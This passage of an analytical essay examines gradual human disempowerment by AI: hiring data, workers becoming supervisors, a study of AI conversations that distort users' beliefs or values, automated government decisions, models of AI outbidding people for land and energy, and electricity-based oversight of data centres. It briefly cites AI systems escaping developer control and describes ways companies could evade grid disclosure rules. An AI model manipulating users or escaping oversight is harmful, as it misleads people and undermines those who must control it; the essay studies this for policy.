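For now, AI companies need many electricians and builders to put up data centres, and these workers could delay construction by striking. They would lose much of this bargaining power once the data centres were finished.

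The best argument against AI as the cause of weak hiring is that the weakness began too early. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh. The study found that hiring conditions for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and that nearly half of the eventual 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors doubt that companies could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs within months. They think the more likely causes were rising interest rates and cuts at large technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

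This is good evidence that AI did not start the decline. It is weaker evidence about what has kept hiring low, because more than half of the fall came after June 2023. A firm can also stop filling a job before automating it. Axios lists overhiring during the pandemic and cost-cutting in anticipation of AI among the likely causes, and such cost-cutting resembles the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. However, few employers can have been anticipating ChatGPT in early 2022.

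Entry-level workers are the group to watch. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review of the research, finds little sign of job losses or lower wages across the whole economy through 2025. The effects that do appear are mostly in entry-level jobs highly exposed to AI, while senior employment is largely stable. Barr also sees "relatively little displacement" so far, but Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI may already be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. Drago and Laine predicted that firms would begin by hiring fewer beginners, but firms also do this in ordinary slowdowns, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. If entry-level hiring stayed low in AI-exposed work but recovered elsewhere as interest rates fell, a slowdown would be a much less convincing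 explanation.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Employment figures also cannot show whether people who keep their jobs still make the decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) examines how more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing were experimenting with generative AI. According to its executive summary, the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent three years on the work and held interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies.

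Companies that used the tools increasingly asked professional and technical workers to oversee a process and analyse its results instead of carrying it out by hand. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that the study found no consistent pattern in how the tools changed the skills workers needed.

Workers who become supervisors may have gained influence. A supervisor can stop a process, and someone with less routine paperwork may have more time for important decisions. Many of the companies were trying to remove bottlenecks that kept workers from the tasks they valued most.

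But the planners in the invented office were supervisors too, and their control weakened because they rarely overruled the system and lost practice at doing the work. In a position paper from August 2026, summarised by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who have to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills needed to supervise it.

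The MIT study cannot show which of these is happening, because its companies were experimenting, often with tools that were new to them, and twenty firms that agreed to let researchers in may differ from the rest. An employer could test this fairly easily by slipping known errors into the AI's output every few months and recording how many the supervisors caught. It could also ask them to do some of the work without AI and compare the results with those from a year earlier. If people caught fewer errors each year, supervision would be turning into a formality.

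### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* is the most direct attempt so far to measure loss of influence, though in individuals rather than society. It examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "situational disempowerment", in which a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values.

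A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to cause each kind of harm. An AI confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against her would count as severe distortion of reality. The researchers measured potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values are or what she did next.

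| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
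| The same, in software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases daily. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent the AI's words with little or no change. Some later regretted it and said the messages weren't them.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. One possible explanation, acknowledged in the study, is that some people like being told what to do. If the pattern holds more widely, customer complaints will not push AI companies to fix the problem. Such conversations became more common in feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This may be because the people who send feedback changed over that year, or because users came to trust AI more and told it more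 about themselves.

The measurements are less precise than their decimal places make them look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a case the model rated moderate and the human rated severe would count as agreement. The transcripts probably undercount the people harmed, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never come back to say so. The study covers one company's product in one week, and two of its four authors worked for that company when they published it. The other two helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

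More importantly, the study would miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and looked almost harmless. Yet a company that hands its programming to AI might need its programmers much less, even if none of them acted against their values. A planner who approved the AI's drafts all day would also have scored "none". So the low rates are reassuring about manipulation and delusion, but they are weak evidence about whether institutions still need people.

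### When governments delegate decisions

Governments have let software make decisions about people for years, and older cases show that the right to overrule it can go unused. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. In many cases no official reviewed the finding before the state demanded repayment, with penalties of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% involved no fraud.

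Claimants could appeal to a judge, but the agency had sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer checked. In 2022 the state's supreme court let victims sue for damages. So people could still overrule MiDAS, though for many victims the correction came years too late.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for risk of fraud, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave them no reason for a score. Officials could disagree with a score, but they had no stated reasoning to dispute. The authority wrongly made thousands of families repay large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

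Neither case clearly shows AI taking power. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was far less capable than current AI systems. Dutch officials applied a harsh law that could make a family repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and they would have done a lot of damage even without a model. A simpler explanation for both cases is that governments wanted to catch fraud cheaply and cared too little about the people they accused. Courts, journalists and voters eventually forced them to stop, which is evidence that people still had influence, although people only learn about the failures that someone exposes.

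More recent cases involve more capable systems. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Under Medicare's rules, only a licensed clinician can refuse a treatment. But the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, so the clinician works for a company that gains when she agrees with a proposed refusal. Patients and doctors can appeal.

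In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would rid government contracts of corruption. The government did not explain how people would oversee it. Rama remained legally responsible for Diella, so the appointment may have been mostly publicity. If he did let it choose contractors, a losing bidder would need to know whether any official could reopen the decision.

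When officials use software to make decisions, it is useful to measure how often they overrule it, how long appeals take and how many succeed. Officials may rarely overrule the software because it is good or because they have stopped checking its decisions. An appeals body could find out which by closely reviewing a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody had contested.

### Why the figures might move slowly

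In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason why even capable AI might have small effects. They compare AI with electricity, which transformed factories only over decades, as owners rebuilt them and reorganised the work. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani again argued that the pace of AI's effects would depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital might own software that reads scans very well and still need years to rewrite its contracts, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff.

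This fits the evidence so far. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that AI cuts the time needed for many writing, programming and legal tasks by 15% to more than 50%, yet national employment figures barely changed through 2025. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI benchmarks are a poor guide to how fast people are losing influence. Changes in procedure would be a better guide, such as a bank dropping the second signature on a loan or a ministry letting software close a case.

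Slow adoption of AI is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than it may appear, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires the change to continue in one direction but not to be fast. The main disagreement is over what happens when one organisation finishes reorganising before its competitors. If the competitors can take their time, governments will have years to adapt. If the slow ones go out of business, the pace could rise sharply after a long quiet period. Nobody can tell from the current figures which will happen, but the time between a new AI ability and its routine use in firms is worth tracking, because a shrinking gap would be a bad sign.

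### AI's share of electricity

AI's share of electricity use is an appealing indicator for anyone considering resource governance. Meters are accurate, electricity is hard to use without leaving a trace, and a government could act on the same thing it was measuring.

The figure is inexact, partly because a meter records a building's total electricity use and cannot separate AI from video streaming or email. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so AI's share was smaller. Grid statistics can also omit electricity that customers generate and use on their own sites (behind-the-meter generation). A country whose companies rent AI from abroad would record almost none of the electricity used to run it.

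The figure also understates how fast AI's work grows, because each megawatt-hour does more as chips and software improve.

The indicator is worst at detecting lost influence over decisions, because making a decision can take very little electricity. If the AI in the planning office used a kilowatt-hour on every report, which is a generous allowance, ten thousand reports would take 10 MWh, slightly less than an average American home uses in a year. A regional government could therefore hand over its planning decisions to AI that used only about as much electricity as one house. By contrast, a data centre that generated video clips all day could use as much as a town without taking decisions away from anybody.

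Electricity use is a better guide to absolute disempowerment, since people need electricity for heating, hospitals and water. But AI's share of electricity has to be considered alongside prices and how long homes and other businesses wait for a connection. AI could use half of the electricity without anyone going cold if supply had grown enough, while even a twentieth could make heating unaffordable if supply were tight.

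## Working out when AI would outbid people for land and energy

People lose access to a plot of land or a megawatt-hour of electricity when someone else will pay more for it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outcompete people for both, but they do not work out under what conditions. Several economic models specify those conditions. Their predictions about wages differ, largely because only some of them include a resource in fixed supply.

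### A model with a fixed amount of land

The research group Epoch AI published an essay arguing that AI could push human wages below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. The essay uses a production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to its inputs:

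$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c$$

$Y$ is total output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $W$ is land, and $A$ is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. But land is a fixed factor, which means that investment cannot readily increase its supply. If labour and capital double while land stays the same, output less than doubles.

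AGI counts as labour in the equation. If software can do anything a worker can, starting another copy has the same effect on $L$ as hiring another worker.

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a landowner earns what one more plot would add. Differentiating the equation gives both:

$$\text{wage} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = \frac{aY}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{land rent} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial W} = \frac{cY}{W}$$

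A hypothetical economy has 100 workers, 100 plots of land and an output of 100, with $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.2$. AI then multiplies effective labour and capital by 100, while technology stays constant. Output rises by a factor of $100^{0.8}$, or about 40.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 3,981 | About 40 times higher |
| One person's wage | 0.50 | 0.20 | Falls to about 40% |
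| Rent of one plot | 0.20 | 7.96 | About 40 times higher |
| Plots that one wage can rent | 2.5 | 0.025 | Falls to a hundredth |

Wages fall because a hundred times as much labour shares the same land. Labour still receives half of all income, but people now supply only 1% of the labour, so they receive 0.5% of all income and the owners of AI receive the rest of labour's half.

The last row of the table is the most robust. Dividing the wage by the land rent gives

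$$\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{land rent}} = \frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{L}$$

Output cancels out of the ratio of wages to land rent, and so does technology. If technology had improved tenfold over the same period, wages would have risen to about four times their old level and land rent to about 400 times. A worker could then buy about four times as much of the economy's output, but her wage would still rent only about a hundredth as much land as before.

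### People who own land and people who do not

In this example, income rises from 0.7 to about 8.2 for a worker who owns one plot and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for a worker who owns no land. Owning about 4% of a plot would make up for the lost wages, because the rent on it has risen so much. But an income that buys the same goods as before would rent only a fortieth as much land, so a tenant who owns a small share of a plot could still lose her home.

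The landowner's advantage lasts only while others respect her property rights. Epoch AI's essay does not rule out people eventually losing their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution. Even while she keeps the land, the rent does not restore the implicit influence her job gave her.

The same ratio gives a rough condition for when people could no longer afford land at all. If a person needs $n$ plots for her home and food, her whole wage is too little once

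$$L > \frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{n}$$

If there are 100 plots and each person needs half a plot, that happens when effective labour passes 500, five times its original level. Better crops and taller buildings would reduce $n$, so technology can protect people here even though it doesn't affect the ratio.

The example exaggerates how much land matters. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the share of income going to natural resources below 5% and find that it is not appreciably rising. If $c$ is 0.05 and the other exponents keep their proportions, the same hundredfold expansion cuts wages by about 21% instead of 60%. Technology would then have to improve by only 26% to make up the loss, rather than 150%.

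Land would also stay affordable for longer. Effective labour could now grow about 24-fold, rather than fivefold, before a full wage no longer paid for half a plot. But if the amount of AI labour kept doubling, effective labour would go from the old limit to the new one in little more than two doublings.

### Forecasts of wages below subsistence

Whether wages measured in goods fall depends on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for the scarcity of land. Epoch AI's essay argues that it could for many years, because more AI means more research, which raises productivity. But productivity cannot grow forever. At 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI lowers wages even if capital grows just as fast.

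Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farmers could raise yields, so wages stayed near subsistence. They could not stay below it for long, because workers who earned too little to live on died, and the scarcity of labour pushed wages back up. AGI would remove that limit, because AI systems would keep supplying labour even when people could no longer live on their wages. Pay could then fall towards the cost of the energy that an AI system uses.

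The essay puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are its author's guesses, as the equation contains no dates. They also allow for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to trust AI with management.

The two forecasts have different causes. In the next 20 years, the main risk the essay describes is that AI could multiply faster than railways, factories and other physical capital, leaving too much labour for the existing equipment. Land and energy become the main constraint only later, so somebody who accepts the one-in-three figure should not expect control of land to remove most of that risk.

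The essay also concerns wages, not welfare. Its author is broadly optimistic that people could live comfortably on investments, state support and charity.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how much a fixed factor matters in a more detailed model. The model divides all work into small tasks, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain for people. Without a fixed factor, wages in the model rise forever. With a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. The fixed factor reduces the return on new machines, so investors stop adding them, and automation overtakes the supply of capital that made human work valuable.

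In another version of the model, Korinek and Suh let AI automate research too. Wages then rise again after collapsing, because technology improves so quickly. Korinek and Suh think both faster research and a fixed factor are likely, but they do not combine them in one model. They therefore leave open the most important question for long-run wages, which is whether faster research would raise wages more than a fixed factor would lower them.

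### Whether comparative advantage protects people

Many economists would reply that people can keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than another producer would, so everyone has a comparative advantage in something. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this to medicine. Suppose a given amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value by conducting a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. AI is five times better than the doctor, but the doctor keeps the job because using AI for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

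Epoch AI's essay accepts the principle of comparative advantage but argues that it does not protect wages. The principle shows that people and AI can both gain from trading with each other, but not that people would gain enough to buy food. Someone who will work for almost nothing can always find something to do. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

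Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, as Smith notes. People still replaced them because the urban land their stables occupied and the time people spent on them had become more valuable for other uses. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this reasoning to people, arguing that if AI can do the same work with fewer physical resources, its owners would gain more by running more AI with the resources that keep a worker alive.

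The argument from comparative advantage therefore needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people. A shortage of computing power is such a limit because a human doctor does not need chips, but a shortage of energy is not, because both AI and the doctor need energy. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he wrote that the economic danger was less that AI would take all the jobs than that it would take too much land and energy. For this reason, he favoured some legal limit on data centres, which would restrict AI but not the doctor. Smith himself thus links protecting wages to governing resources.

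Smith is not sure that governments will need to act. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests to him that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. Such a limit would protect workers without any policy for as long as it lasted.

According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), if total computing can never exceed some maximum, and replacing the people who do an essential physical job would take more than that maximum, some of the work must stay with people. The limit has to apply to computing itself, because under a cap on electricity, total computing could still grow as chips became more efficient.

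Such a limit would also become more expensive over time. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages then rise steadily instead of collapsing. The policy costs little at first, but eventually the economy loses almost 100% of the output it could have produced. The government would therefore face the most pressure to lift the limit when people relied on it most.

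In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) offers a more hopeful argument about wages. He imagines sending 1% of workers to a zone without AGI, where they could produce and earn what they did before. If a competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as possible, moving them there cannot raise total output. Workers as a group must therefore earn at least as much after AGI as before, although some may earn less.

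Restrepo adds that the argument fails if AGI uses a finite resource that human workers also need. The workers in his imagined zone need land to live on and farm, and in Epoch AI's model the rent on that land rises whenever AI expands. A government that reserved enough land and power for people could restore the condition the argument depends on. This is an inference from his reasoning, not something he proposes.

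Even then, good wages would not preserve people's influence. In Restrepo's model, a worker's pay approaches the value of the computing needed to replace her. Pay stops rising while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. "If tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice," he writes. Such workers could be better paid than today's, but striking would give them no leverage.

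### When cheaper AI raises the rent on scarce things

In Epoch AI's essay, AI uses land to produce things. People could also bid up the price of land among themselves, using money they save because AI has made other goods cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) works out when this happens. In its model, people spend on an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. As automation improves, the price of the automated good falls towards zero.

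Song finds that the total rent on the fixed good follows an exact rule:

$$pS = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,(M - qX)$$

Here $p$ is the price of the fixed good and $S$ is the amount that exists, so $pS$ is the total rent. $M$ is the economy's total resources apart from the fixed good, $q$ is the price of the automated good and $X$ is the quantity people buy. The ratio $\beta/\gamma$ measures how much people value the fixed good compared with everything else. The rent rises only when total spending on the automated good, $qX$, falls.

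Suppose $M$ is 100, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, and people spend 40 on AI services. The total rent on land is 60. Then the price of AI services halves.

| How much more people buy | Spending on AI services | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more | 30 | 70 |
| Twice as much | 40 | 60 |
| Two and a half times as much | 50 | 50 |

Cheap AI does not always make land expensive. If people soon have all the AI services they want, they spend the savings competing for land, and rents rise. If they keep finding new uses for AI, they may spend more on it in total and have less left for land. Song's simulations produce all three outcomes, which differ only in how quickly people lose interest in more of the automated good.

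This rule is less reassuring for real data centres, because Song's model assumes that making the automated good takes none of the fixed good. A data centre needs a site, so when people buy more AI services, its owner may bid for more land even as customers bid for less. One result that Song lists as counting against his theory is a rise in rents on fixed resources along with total spending on AI, after allowing for changes in total resources and supply. That would mean the theory is wrong about how the two are connected, and direct competition from data centres would be one explanation.

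Song also calculates how much of the scarce land each person ends up using. Once people have paid for AI services, each person's share is a weighted average of her share of spending power and her share of land ownership. If the two count equally, someone with 1% of the spending power and no land uses 0.5% of the land. If she also owned 1% of the land, she would use 1%.

Redistributing land can therefore either reduce or increase inequality in access. In Song's simulation, sharing land equally halves this inequality when the people with the most money also own the most land. But if the landowners have little other income, as with some farmers, equal sharing takes away land that had made up for their lack of money, and inequality rises. To predict the effect of a reform, a government would need to know how both land and money are distributed among the same people.

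### Why computing might not earn a lasting rent

Chips are scarce today, but whoever controls them may not receive a scarcity rent indefinitely. A scarcity rent is income an owner receives because an input is scarce, beyond what it costs to supply. Song simulates two cases. In the first, the stock of computing is fixed, but each unit does more work as technology improves, and customers want a fixed amount of output. The rent on computing falls from 64 to almost nothing. In the second, a hard limit keeps total output below what customers want, and the rent rises from 446 to 607.

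The outcome depends on whether people still want more AI work than the computers can produce. Likewise, the right to use a fixed number of megawatt-hours of electricity would keep its value only if demand for AI work grew at least as fast as efficiency.

Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They treat computing as a kind of capital. A sudden advance in AI makes computing very profitable for a while, but investors respond by building more of it, until it earns the same return as other capital. This may take a long time.

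In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that while computing is scarce, people earn wages because their work saves some of it. If computing becomes plentiful and AI can work without people, the price of computing falls to zero, workers who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and the income goes to whoever owns the opportunities to use computing. If every task still requires a person, perhaps because the law makes someone accountable for the result, all the income goes to labour. Garicano's example is radiology, where demand for radiologists and their pay are at record highs, although AI beat them in some tests by 2017.

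In Garicano's model, a rule requiring human involvement can help workers more than a chip shortage can. Such a rule would also keep institutions dependent on people, provided those people did more than sign forms.

Control of a resource can be valuable even when its rent is low. Song notes that even if computing earned no rent, its owners could exclude others or gain political influence. Similarly, a town's water company may earn a modest profit and still be able to close every factory in the town by cutting off their water.

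### How easily other inputs can replace land

The production function in Epoch AI's essay sets the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else at exactly 1. This elasticity is high when users can easily switch from an expensive input to a cheaper one. If it is below 1, land becomes a tighter bottleneck, and Trammell and Korinek explain that its share of income would eventually approach 100%. If it is above 1, the economy can grow with little drag from land. They choose 1 as a compromise because no drag at all seems too optimistic to them.

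This choice greatly affects what people can afford. When labour and capital grow 100-fold together, the wage measured in land falls by a factor of $100^{1/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between land and the other inputs combined. The wage falls tenfold if $\sigma = 2$ and 10,000-fold if $\sigma = 0.5$, so the hundredfold figure is not a forecast.

The outcome also depends on how closely AI can substitute for people. The essay assumes it is a perfect substitute. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where it is an imperfect one and all technical progress goes into machines. Under their condition, if land receives 5% of income, wages measured in goods keep rising as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. If land receives 20%, the threshold is 5. Wages therefore fall only when AI is a very close substitute for people, though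 it doesn't have to be as close when land receives a larger share of income.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a comparable gap in a model without land. Labour's share of income begins to fall when the elasticity of substitution between AI and people passes 1, but wages fall only beyond a higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, workers get richer while receiving a smaller share of income, as they have recently in the United States.

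### Land and energy are not equally fixed

If electricity becomes expensive, companies can build power stations, which should bring the price back towards the cost of new supply, but they cannot add land in the same way. Epoch AI's essay groups land with energy as inputs that investment cannot expand, which is true of energy only in the very long run.

Trammell and Korinek point out that sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses. Energy use could therefore double about 12 times before it matched the energy from sunlight. At 2% growth a year, this would take around 430 years. But they also calculate that full automation could raise economic growth more than tenfold, even with land as a constraint. If energy use grew at 20% a year, this would take less than 50 years.

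Other limits could arrive earlier. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models the supply of energy together with the Earth's ability to get rid of waste heat, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. It takes the growth of AI's demand as given, so it can show what continued growth would lead to but not whether growth will continue. Because solar panels take up space, a lasting shortage of energy would also partly be a shortage of land.

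Land also allows some flexibility, because plots are not interchangeable. A data centre can stand in a desert where few people want to live, so AI could expand there for a long time without raising city rents. People and AI compete directly for places that suit both, such as level ground near a town with water and a strong grid connection. A model with a single $W$ leaves out these differences, so it probably overstates how soon people would lose their homes, though it may understate the pressure on particular towns.

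### Today's grid shortages

Data centres are currently short of electricity mostly because they lack grid connections. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that US data centres' power demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. New lines and connections can take years (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). According to Gillett (2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*), the United States has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to the right places. A single campus in Abilene, Texas, is expected to draw 1,200 MW at its peak, as much as about 313,000 typical family homes.

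Experts disagree about how much power supply limits AI. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power the main constraint on AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* links to an article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It estimates that AI data centres worldwide had reached about 30,000 MW of power capacity by the end of 2025, similar to New York State's peak demand. Both views could be right over different periods. A company with finished chips but no grid connection cannot use them this year, but it can find other power within several years.

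Companies are already doing so. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that behind-the-meter generation will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. It also found that a shortage of large gas turbines was easier to overcome than many had feared, because other manufacturers supplied different equipment. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists the obstacles as local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment. More training and more factories could relieve the shortages. Local opposition may last longer, but it is a political limit rather than a natural one.

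A regulator could tell a temporary shortage from lasting scarcity by comparing the price that buyers pay with the full cost of new supply. Suppose new electricity costs $80 per MWh to produce and deliver, but AI companies will pay $200 because they cannot wait. A supplier selling 100 MW all year would collect about $105 million above that cost, which is called scarcity rent. If the shortage is temporary, rivals will build new supply and the price will fall back towards $80. Contracts for delivery in ten years would already be priced near $80. If those contracts also cost $200, buyers expect something to keep new suppliers out.

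A permanent government cap on grid connections would turn a temporary shortage into a lasting one. Companies that already had connections would collect the extra profit from the scarcity unless the state taxed it. The cap would also give AI companies a stronger reason to generate their own power, so a government that controlled only the public grid could lose its leverage within a few years.

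## Making electricity supply conditional

Suppose a company wants to connect a 1 GW AI data centre to the public grid. At full load it would use 8.76 TWh a year, about as much as 830,000 US homes. Before the data centre can open, a utility has to study the request, build lines and transformers, and sign a contract, usually under a regulator's rules. The energy-lever proposal is to use these steps to govern AI. In return for power, the company would have to disclose what it runs, let inspectors check this, report changes and accept that officials could cut its supply.

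Supporters of the proposal are mostly concerned with sudden dangers, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. They think the proposal would affect gradual disempowerment less directly. Electricity rules could show the public how fast AI is expanding and give people a chance to object. The rules could also make data centres pay their full grid costs, accept interruptions and avoid crowding out households. Supporters do not expect these rules to prevent gradual disempowerment on their own, and want them alongside controls on chips, cloud companies and AI models.

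The data centre in this example is large even by the industry's standards. Data centres of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* by Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand rose by 17% in 2025, which implies a total of about 485 TWh. The IEA expects around 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The increase from 2025 to 2030 equals the consumption of 53 data centres the size of the example.

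Governments already attach conditions to electricity for computing. They adopted the rules below to protect reliability, control costs or reduce emissions, not to preserve people's influence over AI.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec's blockchain category | Cryptocurrency operations of 50 kW or more | Protecting supply for other customers |
| Ireland's connection policy | New data centres | Reliability and climate |
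| Singapore's capacity allocation | New data centres | Saving scarce power and land, and climate |
| European Union (EU) reporting | Data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy efficiency and climate |
| Texas's 2025 large-load law | New customers of 75 MW or more | Reliability and cost |
| US federal orders of June 2026 | Customers of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines | Faster connections, reliability and fair cost-sharing |

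### What the application could reveal

A utility normally asks a company applying for electricity how much it needs, where and when. Under the energy-lever proposal, the company would also have to name the site's owner and main customers, and say whether it will train the most capable AI models or run them for users. It would have to list its backup generators and any essential services, such as hospital records, that share the building.

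Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, already treats cryptocurrency mining differently from other computing. Customers who want power for mining must apply for it specifically, and the utility can reject an incomplete or incorrect application. If it discovers within five years of connection that a customer who declared another use is mining, it can impose different connection costs. Hydro-Québec had also set aside 300 MW for new blockchain customers. In late 2022, with about 270 MW still unallocated, it asked its regulator to let it use that power for other purposes.

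AI data centres would be harder to classify than cryptocurrency mines, whose specialised machines do one job all year. An AI data centre can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and its owner may rent the computers to a cloud company that rents them to somebody else. The company would therefore have to disclose what it allows customers to do, and keep that disclosure up to date.

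Officials would also need a way to check the answers. Supporters of the proposal suggest that a separate AI or cybersecurity authority could inspect the site, because they do not want grid engineers to judge AI models. The utility would supply power once that authority approved the site. Many utilities already wait for a building or fire inspector's approval before connecting a new building.

Electricity meters could help the inspectors. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two main kinds of AI work draw power. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, but the load can drop to 20–25% within seconds when the chips pause to exchange results. The load from inference, the work of answering users, rises and falls with the time of day and the day of the week. If a company declared only inference but its meter showed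 the pattern of training, an inspector would have a reason to visit. This would not be conclusive, because batteries inside the building can smooth out the pattern.

An electricity meter cannot show what a site's AI output is used for, so the customer list would be the most useful part of the form for detecting gradual disempowerment. If government departments and banks were buying much more of that output each year, the list would give officials an early sign that these institutions were delegating more to AI, which no statistics office now records.

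#### Splitting the project into small sites

The company could avoid the form by keeping each site below the size at which it applies. If the threshold were 50 MW, it could build 21 sites of 48 MW each and still have slightly more than 1 GW. This would work well for inference, because separate computers can answer separate questions. Training one large model across many sites is harder because the sites need very fast links between them, but it is possible even when they are far apart.

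Several applications from companies with the same owner, or shared orders for chips or fibre-optic cable, would reveal a plan to split one large project across several sites. A rule could counter this by adding together all the sites that one company controls or that serve one customer. This would need a national register, because each utility knows only about its own applicants.

Texas already has some of the rules that conditional supply would need. Its 2025 law requires large customers to disclose whether they are making a substantially similar request elsewhere in the state, describe their backup generators, and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. Legislators wanted to discourage speculative applications, in which a developer requests power in several places but intends to build in only one. By late 2025, large customers had asked the state's main grid operator for more than 200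 GW, over twice its record demand. To identify developers who intend to build at every site, Texas would have to require applicants to disclose that as well.

### Refusing, delaying or limiting the connection

Disclosure gives officials leverage only if something the company wants depends on it. The utility could refuse the connection, or offer less capacity, a later date or a less secure supply. Firm service means the grid operator plans to supply the customer even at peak demand. A customer with non-firm service may have to cut its use when the grid is short of power, but can often connect sooner.

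The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) approved a choice of this kind for data centres that share a site with a power station in the region run by PJM, the largest US grid operator. These data centres can take interim non-firm service until new lines are ready, reserve a fixed amount of firm service, or accept non-firm service permanently. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) describes an "anti-toggling" rule that stops customers switching between firm and non-firm service to exploit market conditions. An AI rule would need a similar provision, because otherwise a company could accept disclosure to get an early connection and drop the arrangement once it no longer needed that connection.

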